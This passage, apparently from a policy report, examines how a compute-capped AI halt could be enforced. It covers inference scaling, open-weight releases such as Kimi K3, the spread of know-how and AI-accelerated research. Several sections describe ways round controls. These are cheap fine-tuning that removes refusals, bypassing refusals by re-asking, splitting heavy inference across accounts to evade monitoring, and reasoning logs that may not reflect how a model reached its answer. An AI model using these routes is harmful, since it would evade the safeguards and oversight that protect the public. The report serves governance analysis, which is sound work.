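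The gains in the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

The method also somewhat overstates the models' abilities. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. A user without an answer key would do worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether it was right and 8.3 when it didn't. This problem doesn't arise in hacking, because attackers can see whether they got in.

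Hacking is also where extra tokens help most consistently. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they hit the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the gain as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task tested takes a person 12 hours.

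AISI found that AI agents need millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour and billions for a week-long task. The Last Ones, one of its simulations, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An inspector who tested a new model with a smaller budget might approve it without learning what it could do.

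### Where the returns stop

More tokens can make up for only so much missing training. McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on The Last Ones, stopped making progress well before its 100-million-token limit, while some newer models were still improving. In AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, the testers planted no weaknesses in the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. The newer models had help, because AISI had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

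Ruiloba Portilla found the same limit across public benchmarks. Among models released in each half-year, scores leveled off beyond some number of tokens, and models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. The advantage of more training compute was greatest on hard tasks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On an easier test, the smaller model gained more per token.

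Ruiloba Portilla did this work in a MIRI fellowship with Barnett as mentor, and MIRI's draft treaty depends on training thresholds. AISI has no such stake, and its results also show that weaker models stop benefiting from extra tokens sooner. If that holds, a capped model would benefit least on the long, difficult jobs that people fear most, and the 0.7 exponent would overstate the benefit on those jobs.

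But Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens a model can use before its score levels off has generally grown over time, although the gain per token has shown no clear trend. Better agent software could also raise this limit for existing models, without any training that would count toward a cap.

### Inference inside training

So far the extra compute has gone into answering users, which Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls inference at deployment. Developers can also run a model at length to produce material for training another model, or a better version of the same one. Ord calls this inference during training, and argues that the two have very different consequences for regulators. A cap on training can cover the inference used to make a model, if the law defines training to include it, but not the inference users run on the finished model.

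Suppose a developer uses a 100-billion-weight model to produce a trillion tokens of training text, generating 100 tokens for each one good enough to keep. This takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a new model of the same size on that text takes only 6 × 10^23, which is under the draft treaty's cap. If the definition let inspectors count only the final run, the developer could legally use 20 times the cap to generate the text.

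Repeating this process could in principle carry a model a long way. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, is Ord's example:

1. The program started with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning.
2. It played 25,000 games against itself, using thousands of calls to the network per move to search through possible continuations. The search made it a much stronger player than the network alone.
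3. It then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so the network could play nearly as well without searching.
4. It repeated the cycle with the improved network.

Within three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, an earlier program that had defeated a world champion, by 100 games to none. After 40 days, its estimated rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

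Ord does not know whether language models can improve in this way. Unlike Go, most useful work has no unambiguous measure of success, and as of October 2025 no company had publicly shown the cycle working for language models. Ruiloba Portilla could not tell from public data whether companies were attempting it, but found that the conditions for it were in place, since running a model to produce good reasoning is becoming much cheaper. Under a halt, the cycle would at least be detectable cheating, because every round includes training and the draft treaty caps post-training as well.

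### Cost and the need for chips

Heavy inference needs a lot of hardware, which inspectors might find, but a cluster small enough to go unregistered may be enough for some long tasks. The 100-billion-weight model needs about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, could do this in under two hours even at a tenth of their top speed. At that speed, they could process a billion tokens, enough for some tasks that take a person a week, in about a day and a half. The real times could be shorter, because most of an agent's tokens are text it has already read, which software can reprocess with little compute, or longer, because a model under the cap would probably need more tokens than the stronger ones AISI tested. The weaker model might also fail the tasks however many tokens it used.

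To replace a large workforce by running a thousand such tasks a week, an owner would need about 3,300 H100s at that speed, which would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether states could find a cluster of a few thousand chips. But the owner would not need to keep the chips in one place because, as Ord points out, inference is much easier to spread over many locations than training. Two hundred sites with 16 chips each could work on separate tasks without fast links between them and, unlike a scattered training run, would lose no efficiency. The purchases would be easier to find than the buildings, so the chip register matters even more for inference than for training.

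The cost of inference also makes stolen or freely downloaded weights less useful. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord imagined a system that does human-level work for $10,000 an hour, when training alone might have brought the price down to a dollar. Few people would use it at $10,000 an hour, and anyone who stole the weights would still have to pay to run them.

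Ord notes an exception for someone who wants help making a biological or chemical weapon. That person needs good answers to only a few questions and can spend heavily on each, so with enough inference, more models would be good enough. Heavy spending on one task may still not be much money. In the AISI tests, the median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network cost $168. Constantin (2026) reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

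Prices are also falling too fast for cost to be a lasting protection. Ruiloba Portilla calculated how quickly the cost of reaching each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks had fallen. The median was 73× a year, and a different method of averaging, with one distorted score left out, gave 27×. At those rates, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost between $140 and $370 in a year. Some of the decline comes from new models and faster chips, which a halt would slow, so prices would probably fall less quickly afterward.

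### What monitoring inference would require

To control inference as the draft treaty would control training, inspectors would need to know who is running a model, which model it is, how much compute goes into each task and what the task is for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible methods for monitoring, verifying and restricting inference. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them, but most of these methods assume that whoever runs the model is cooperating. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, though a second reviewer checked seven, agreed on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

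Training is easier to monitor than inference because it is a long job, usually run for one large customer that a cloud company can identify. Inference consists of small requests, many of them sent automatically by other software. Someone who wants to use 100 times the usual tokens on one problem can split the work into 100 ordinary requests and send them from different accounts. The slow cables that would prevent training in a declared facility would still let inference run normally, and dangerous requests can't be distinguished from harmless ones at the hardware level.

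Ord sees a deeper difficulty in any rule that counts inference. A training threshold separates potentially dangerous models from safe ones, but a limit on inference would have to distinguish dangerous uses of the same model. Enforcing it would mean looking at what people ask, which could reveal their medical problems, business plans or political views, while a record that a company trained a model reveals little about anyone's private life. Ansari notes that the legal rules for monitoring users' questions are much less developed than the technology.

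Caparelli Piochi proposes three more modest rules. Companies would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can use, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records for auditors of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The rules don't require a research breakthrough, and the EU could add them to the code of practice under its AI Act, where developers are already expected to take inference compute into account. But they work only where a company runs the model for its customers, because someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware can ignore a declared limit. Even then, the recorded reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

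Governments could also act earlier, when a model learns to use long reasoning well. Ord suggested regulating models above 10^26 FLOP, and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them for heavy inference. Under the draft treaty, governments could do something similar by leaving reasoning training off the list of approved techniques. That would make new models worse at using extra tokens but would not affect existing reasoning models.

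### How much of the cap survives

Inference scaling shortens the time a cap on training compute stays effective, but does not make the cap useless. If using 100 times the tokens is worth 25 times the training compute, the time a capped developer needs to match Grok 4 falls from 5.7 years to 2.7 if training requirements fall 3× a year, and from 2.7 years to 1.3 if they fall 10×. The reduction is smaller if the faster estimates of catch-up already include some longer reasoning, as Scher's probably does. It is larger if models learn to use still more tokens. Each further tenfold increase in tokens would shorten the time by about a year and a half at the slower rate and eight months at the faster one.

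Governments could restore the margin by lowering the cap 25-fold, to 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that in a month, so inspectors would again have to look for very small clusters. A lower cap would also not restrict today's strongest models, which would stay in use and gain the most from extra tokens. When a halt began, the most capable systems would therefore be existing models with large token budgets, and they could keep improving as people found better ways to run them.

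For those models, control would shift from the training run to the places that hold the weights and the chips. A few companies run the strongest closed models in large data centers. Inspectors could visit these centers, and a government could limit the number of chips available there for inference without reading users' questions. Such a limit would restrict uses that need thousands of copies of a model, including automated AI research. It would not stop a single dangerous task, which needs only a few chips. To prevent such tasks, governments would have to rely on the companies' safeguards and on keeping the weights from being copied.

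## Released weights that cannot be recalled

Governments can guard a model's weights only while few people hold them, and an open-weight release lets anyone download, run and adapt them. It gives users more than paid online access, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers, but less than fully open-source software, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws the same distinctions and argues that open weights are hard to regulate because users can run and modify them locally without continuing to depend on the developer.

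Theft also spreads weights, but on a smaller scale. A thief has one copy and usually has a reason to keep it private, so investigators have few suspects. If the thief posts the file online, the effect is the same as a release.

A developer's own copies are easier to deal with than released weights. If a halt required a company to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could never be sure that no backup survived, but they would know who had held the model and could watch that company's chips for signs that someone was running it.

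### Why a release is permanent

Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model at its release. The *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced it in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and the company published those weights on July 27. The download is 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

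Chinese open-weight models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times by July 2026, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Download counts usually include repeated and automatic downloads, so there are far fewer separate copies, but still far too many for anyone to trace.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who releases the weights permanently loses all these options.

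No known method could verify that every copy of a released model was gone. An inspector can confirm that a disk has been overwritten by having it filled with random data and then reading the data back. But the owner could have copied the weights to another disk first, and an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file. A stored disk also uses no power, so inspectors couldn't find it by its electricity use, as they might find a cluster of chips.

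### The floor under a halt

A halt can stop new training, but it can't reduce the capability available to the public below that of the best model already released. The table shows how quickly this minimum has risen, using scores from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Training FLOP |
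|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 146 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | Not known |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 156 (preliminary) | Not known |

The K3 score is an early estimate from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), who applied Epoch AI's method to the first benchmark results and gave a 90% interval of 154 to 158. Based on that score, the floor rose about 14 points a year. Each year of delay therefore means a halt would start from a higher floor, whatever happens to chips or training methods.

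Every model in the table with a known training figure was trained with three to six times the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. On the first day of a halt, a developer who obeyed the cap could not build any of these models from scratch with the same methods, but anyone could download them. The draft treaty's limit on post-training would keep the capability available to everyone roughly constant, apart from gains from better agent software and longer running.

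If a released model turned out to be dangerous, controlling it would mean controlling every machine that could run it, so the size of those machines matters more than the size of the cluster that trained it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. It repeated the following steps for each day from January 1 to May 28:

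1. Find the open-weight model with the highest score released by that day.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than this open one.
3. Count the days between the two dates.

The average of these counts is the lag. The second step depends on what "significantly better" means, because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, and requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the lag to six months.

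Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months, averaged over the period since January 2023. The rise from three to four months is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, because the estimate depends heavily on the test used. Both estimates are probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public tests.

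Hacking skills matter more to governments than general scores, and there the lag looks longer.

| Source and date | Skill | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Working out furniture assembly from photos | Several | About 7 months |

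AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly stronger than these results suggest. The newer figures for hacking and furniture come from Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models*.

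A different analysis, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that open models are catching up faster. It divided the history of language models into three eras and timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. The time roughly halved with each era. But these figures measure the time to match one fixed model, and closed developers had released better models by then. The researchers also chose the benchmarks partly by taste, and they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work although K3 beats it on their tests.

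Estimates of how far K3 trailed the American frontier also depend on the test. Using the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scaling01 found a gap of about a month and a half. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, which Moonshot had also emphasized in its own tests. On FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

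These figures all measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one. For a halt, it is more useful to forecast how long the public will have to wait for what the best closed model can do now. Scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and expected them to match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of April 2026, around March 2027, a wait of 11 months (with a range of roughly 9 to 14). Mythos Preview was a big jump, and AISI warns that its own lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat such jumps.

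### Models that developers hold back

The published lags start from the day a closed model comes out, but developers finish models earlier and sometimes never release them. The true lag is roughly:

true lag = measured lag + closed developer's delay before release − open developer's delay before release

OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, three and a half months before the public got its sibling, Fable 5, in June. If open developers release their models soon after finishing them, a lag of four months measured by release dates could mean a true lag of seven or more. Scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month by itself, and that in mid-2026 they were also holding back their best models because the legal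 rules for releasing them were unclear.

Long delays before release already occurred with GPT-4, so they affect the size of the lag more than its trend. A longer true lag makes a halt easier to enforce, because more of the most dangerous capability is still confined to a few companies when the halt begins. Theft of the weights could quickly remove that advantage.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

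Anyone can download K3, but very few people own a computer that can run it well. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer that uses this design has 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them. As a result, only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights process each token. But the next token might need any of the experts, so a fast system has to keep all of them in memory.

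The vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for K3. Its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) notes that the model barely fits on a single server with eight B300s, and that it would need at least 16 of the older B200s, which have less memory. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, which suits a company with many customers.

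Hobbyists have run Kimi K3 on much smaller hardware. In the Nvidia forum thread *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, one user describes connecting eight DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, to a brother's eight and running the full model at home. Another user reported a power draw of just over 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. Unsloth, a company that compresses models, reduced K3 to about one bit per weight and ran it on four B200s. A small team ran a three-bit version on a laptop. Their program keeps most of the model on the laptop's disk and reads in the experts that each token needs, about 17 gigabytes at a time.

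| Hardware | Version of the model | Speed (tokens a second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s in one server | As released (K3.1 Pro, same size) | 2,070 across 64 requests | About $54 an hour to rent |
| 32 H100s in four servers | As released | 6 for one request | $64–70 an hour to rent |
| Four B200s | Compressed to about 1 bit | 36 | Not stated |
| 16 DGX Sparks | As released | 15, falling to 8–9 on long texts | About $100,000 to buy |
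| MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory | Compressed to 3 bits | 0.3 | One laptop |

The B300 and H100 speeds come from *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide by Spheron, a company that rents out chips. The Spark price and the laptop result come from user posts on Moonshot AI's page for the model, where other estimates of the cost of suitable hardware reached $1.5 million.

The slow setups can run the model but can't do much with it. At 15 tokens a second, writing a million tokens takes 19 hours, and the Sparks' owner found K3 too slow for programming as an agent. On the laptop, a million tokens would take more than a month. The compressed versions also lose some quality. The laptop version's expert weights are off by about 19% on average. Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6* is weak evidence of the compressed model's quality because it compares the models on a single task,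 an animation of a bursting aquarium.

By contrast, one B300 server, at 2,070 tokens a second, could write 50 million tokens, the most AISI allowed for a single hacking task, in less than seven hours. Under the draft treaty, the owner would probably have to register it, since even a server with eight of the slower B200s is slightly over the limit. The treaty would therefore cover the best small machine for running K3, but only just. Four B200s, at about nine H100-equivalents, would fall below the limit, as would 16 Sparks, which have little raw speed. Rahman's proposed memory limit wouldn't cover the Sparks either, since they don't use high-bandwidth memory.

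If K3 were dangerous, a government could start by shutting down copies on rented servers, because cloud companies know their customers and can switch the chips off. It would then have to find privately owned servers, and after that, desktop computers. Registering the desktops would mean tracking sales of machines that cost around $6,000 each. As Ord argued, the cost of inference would at least keep most of these owners from running many copies.

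### Consumer machines and cheap changes

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Closed models reached K3's level in February 2026, so if that gap still holds, a home computer will be able to run a model about as good as K3 by early 2027. That model would be newer than K3 and have far fewer weights.

A halt would slow this, because someone has to train the small models, but training them takes relatively little compute. Pre-training gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took well under 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could approve a run that small under the draft treaty, so they would have to recognize that it could put strong capabilities on millions of home computers.

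Changing a released model costs far less than training one. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with the weights can train that refusal away. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten examples for under 20 cents, and a finding by AISI that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Suppose someone retrains K3 on 50 examples of a thousand tokens each and goes through them ten times:

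50 × 1,000 × 10 × 6 × 104 billion ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

Removing a model's refusals through post-training can take about 300,000 times less compute than the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft treaty would ban post-training, so no limit on compute could catch it. Often the extra training isn't even necessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

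Closed models are also vulnerable to cheap retraining. The 20-cent experiment used an OpenAI service that let customers retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gomes concludes that restricting open releases misses the core of the problem. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or close the service, while nobody can screen or shut off the retraining of weights that people have already downloaded.

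### Whether today's open models are dangerous

The fact that released weights can't be recalled matters for a halt only if someone releases a model that the halt is meant to prevent, and many people think no one has yet. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

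That reassurance is getting weaker. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix's code can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to work out the flaws and build attacks that need only one click from the victim. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The danger here is serious crime, not the loss of control or mass casualties that most supporters of a halt fear, but nobody can withdraw the model.

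Open models trail the frontier, which delays the danger but does not remove it. If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, governments could have anywhere from four months to more than a year, by the estimates above, to decide on a halt before an open model catches up. A halt within that time could keep the capability with a few companies. A later halt would have to control the machines that run the model.

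Open models also help people who defend computer systems. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' data to a foreign company. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions of attacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls that overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about hacking, where attackers and defenders can use the same tools. Pathogens don't have a similar balance, because a model that helps design one doesn't give people immunity to it.

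Poorer countries have the most to lose from restrictions. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which offer AI chips. Countries without them can't train large models, but they can download small ones and adapt them to their own languages and laws. Gomes argues that cutting off that access would push people toward smugglers and foreign providers whom nobody supervises.

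This objection is stronger against policing inference than against capping training. A halt on training would let these countries keep using every model already released. Extending the halt to the machines that run those models would hurt people with small budgets first, and governments that feel cheated by a treaty have less reason to report hidden chips.

### Whether developers will keep releasing

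The capability of openly available models stops rising if developers stop releasing better ones, and some already have. Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open weights, offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Others have changed what they release. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It still published the weights, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November.

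Moonshot has commercial reasons to keep publishing its weights. Three days after it unveiled K3, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, which spreads it far beyond what Moonshot could serve. American chip controls may strengthen that incentive by keeping Moonshot short of hardware. They may also delay new models. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that the next major releases from Z.ai and Moonshot could slip to 2027, which would lengthen the lag.

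The Chinese government could stop most releases of leading open models, since the strongest ones now come from a few Chinese companies. Analysts quoted in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought in July 2026 that tighter rules might be close. Later that month, Xi Jinping called in a single speech for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

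A ban on releasing new model weights would be one of the easiest parts of a halt to start. It needs no register of chips, and only a few well-known companies train the strongest models. Governments could impose it on the first day, while inspectors were still looking for data centers. It would also have to cover models that developers had trained but not yet published, because a single employee with access to the files could otherwise leak them and give everyone a more capable model within hours.

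## The spread of know-how and the number of capable developers

Even if governments stopped every new release of model weights, people could still learn to train a strong model from scratch. The knowledge they need includes methods, recipes for training data and a good deal of practical skill. Inspectors can count chips and calculate FLOP, but they cannot measure what people know. A halt is easier to enforce while only a few organizations know how to build a leading model.

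### How know-how travels

Researchers at Google and DeepMind published the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and DiLoCo, which made these methods available at once to any competitor with enough chips to use them. The leading American companies now reveal little about how they train their best models, but Chinese developers of open-weight models still describe their methods at length.

Employees who change companies take with them knowledge that papers omit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. About 15 months later, Mistral released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates, a first for a French company. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

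Developers can sometimes reproduce a capability once they know it is possible. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but didn't explain how it was trained and hid its full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. DeepSeek trained an existing model by trial and error on math and programming problems whose answers a program could check, and long, self-correcting reasoning appeared without anyone writing examples of it. The rediscovery may not have been fully independent, because OpenAI later said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

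Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger one's outputs, requires only an account with the stronger model's developer, not contact with its staff. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale distillation to Chinese labs, but outsiders don't know how much it helped them. Scaling01 looked for signs of its effect in benchmark scores and found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index from August–October 2025 onward. Other explanations are possible, because developers who are behind can see which approaches work, and the index tests skills that are easy to train for.

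Under a halt, distillation could raise the capability of freely available models even if nobody trained a new one from scratch. The strongest closed models would stay in service, and people could use their answers to improve a model they had already downloaded. The draft treaty's limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, leaves plenty of room for this. For Kimi K3 it allows:

10^23 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 billion tokens

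That is more text than a million books contain. A company selling that many answers would have a good chance of noticing, so it could do more to prevent distillation than an inspector who counts FLOP.

Ideas are easier to steal than model weights. K3's weights take up over a terabyte, while an algorithm may fit in an email or a conversation. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that companies' security would hold against a well-resourced state. Lifland and colleagues point out that governments could slow the followers by slowing the leaders, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

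### What stays inside the companies

Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and can't easily write it down. A developer has to know which of hundreds of promising ideas will still work in a large run, how to keep 100,000 chips busy when some fail every day, and which mixtures of data went wrong last time. Engineers at Google have said that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly, so a company's record of failures is valuable. The fivefold gap in training compute between Grok 4 and the equally capable GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how much compute such skill can save.

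Anthropic evidently thinks its unpublished knowledge would help competitors. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the information was confidential and could speed up other developers.

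AI models are also starting to spread the skill of writing kernels, small programs that make full use of a particular chip. Researchers need kernels to run experiments efficiently, but few engineers write them well. On KernelBench, a test of this skill, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Fable 5. Anyone with the hardware to run K3 can therefore get help that once required hiring a specialist.

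### How a ban on research would work

Scher has worked out how governments could check the draft treaty's restrictions on research. The main steps would be:

1. Governments define the prohibited research and make it a crime, possibly with prison sentences.
2. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek declare themselves, as do individuals with the relevant skills, and accept monitoring. They can still serve existing models and do permitted research.
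3. They register research plans in advance and submit results for review before publishing them. Software scans their code and experiment logs and alerts inspectors only to possible violations.
4. Inspectors interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country in the room to prevent abuse.
5. Intelligence agencies, rewards for informants and international search warrants help to find projects that nobody has declared.

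Most of these steps work only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Counting every software engineer and chip company employee would raise the number to tens of millions, far too many to interview. Scher expects a credible ban to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave, but calls this estimate speculative.

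A ban would also be easier to evade than a cap on large training runs because experiments are small. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or roughly 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in about 35 hours. The draft treaty would let clusters of up to 16 H100s go unregistered, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size. Methods whose benefits appear only at large scale would be harder to develop in secret.

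Inspectors could still keep secret discoveries out of the largest data centers by reviewing the code of every training run on registered chips and rejecting unfamiliar methods. A secret team could then use its discoveries only on its own hidden chips. Scher considers this check especially valuable.

Precedents for the other steps are mixed. The United States has stationed inspectors full time at nuclear power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. But no country has ever used its right under the convention to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra check, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher acknowledges that a government could misuse the whole system to spy on opponents or suppress legitimate research. None of these steps would stop a state that resumed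 research openly.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A ban that depends on watching a few thousand experts will fail if software can do their work. Even the companies that build AI disagree about how close it is to that point.

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some used up to $23,000 a day.

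If agents do half of the short tasks but people still have to choose the problems, wait for experiments and check results, research as a whole may speed up only a little. When OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", it said that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

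In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its overall progress from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed an unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because a lab might then need growing help from AI just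 to keep up a steady rate.

METR's study of Anthropic found the largest effect. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

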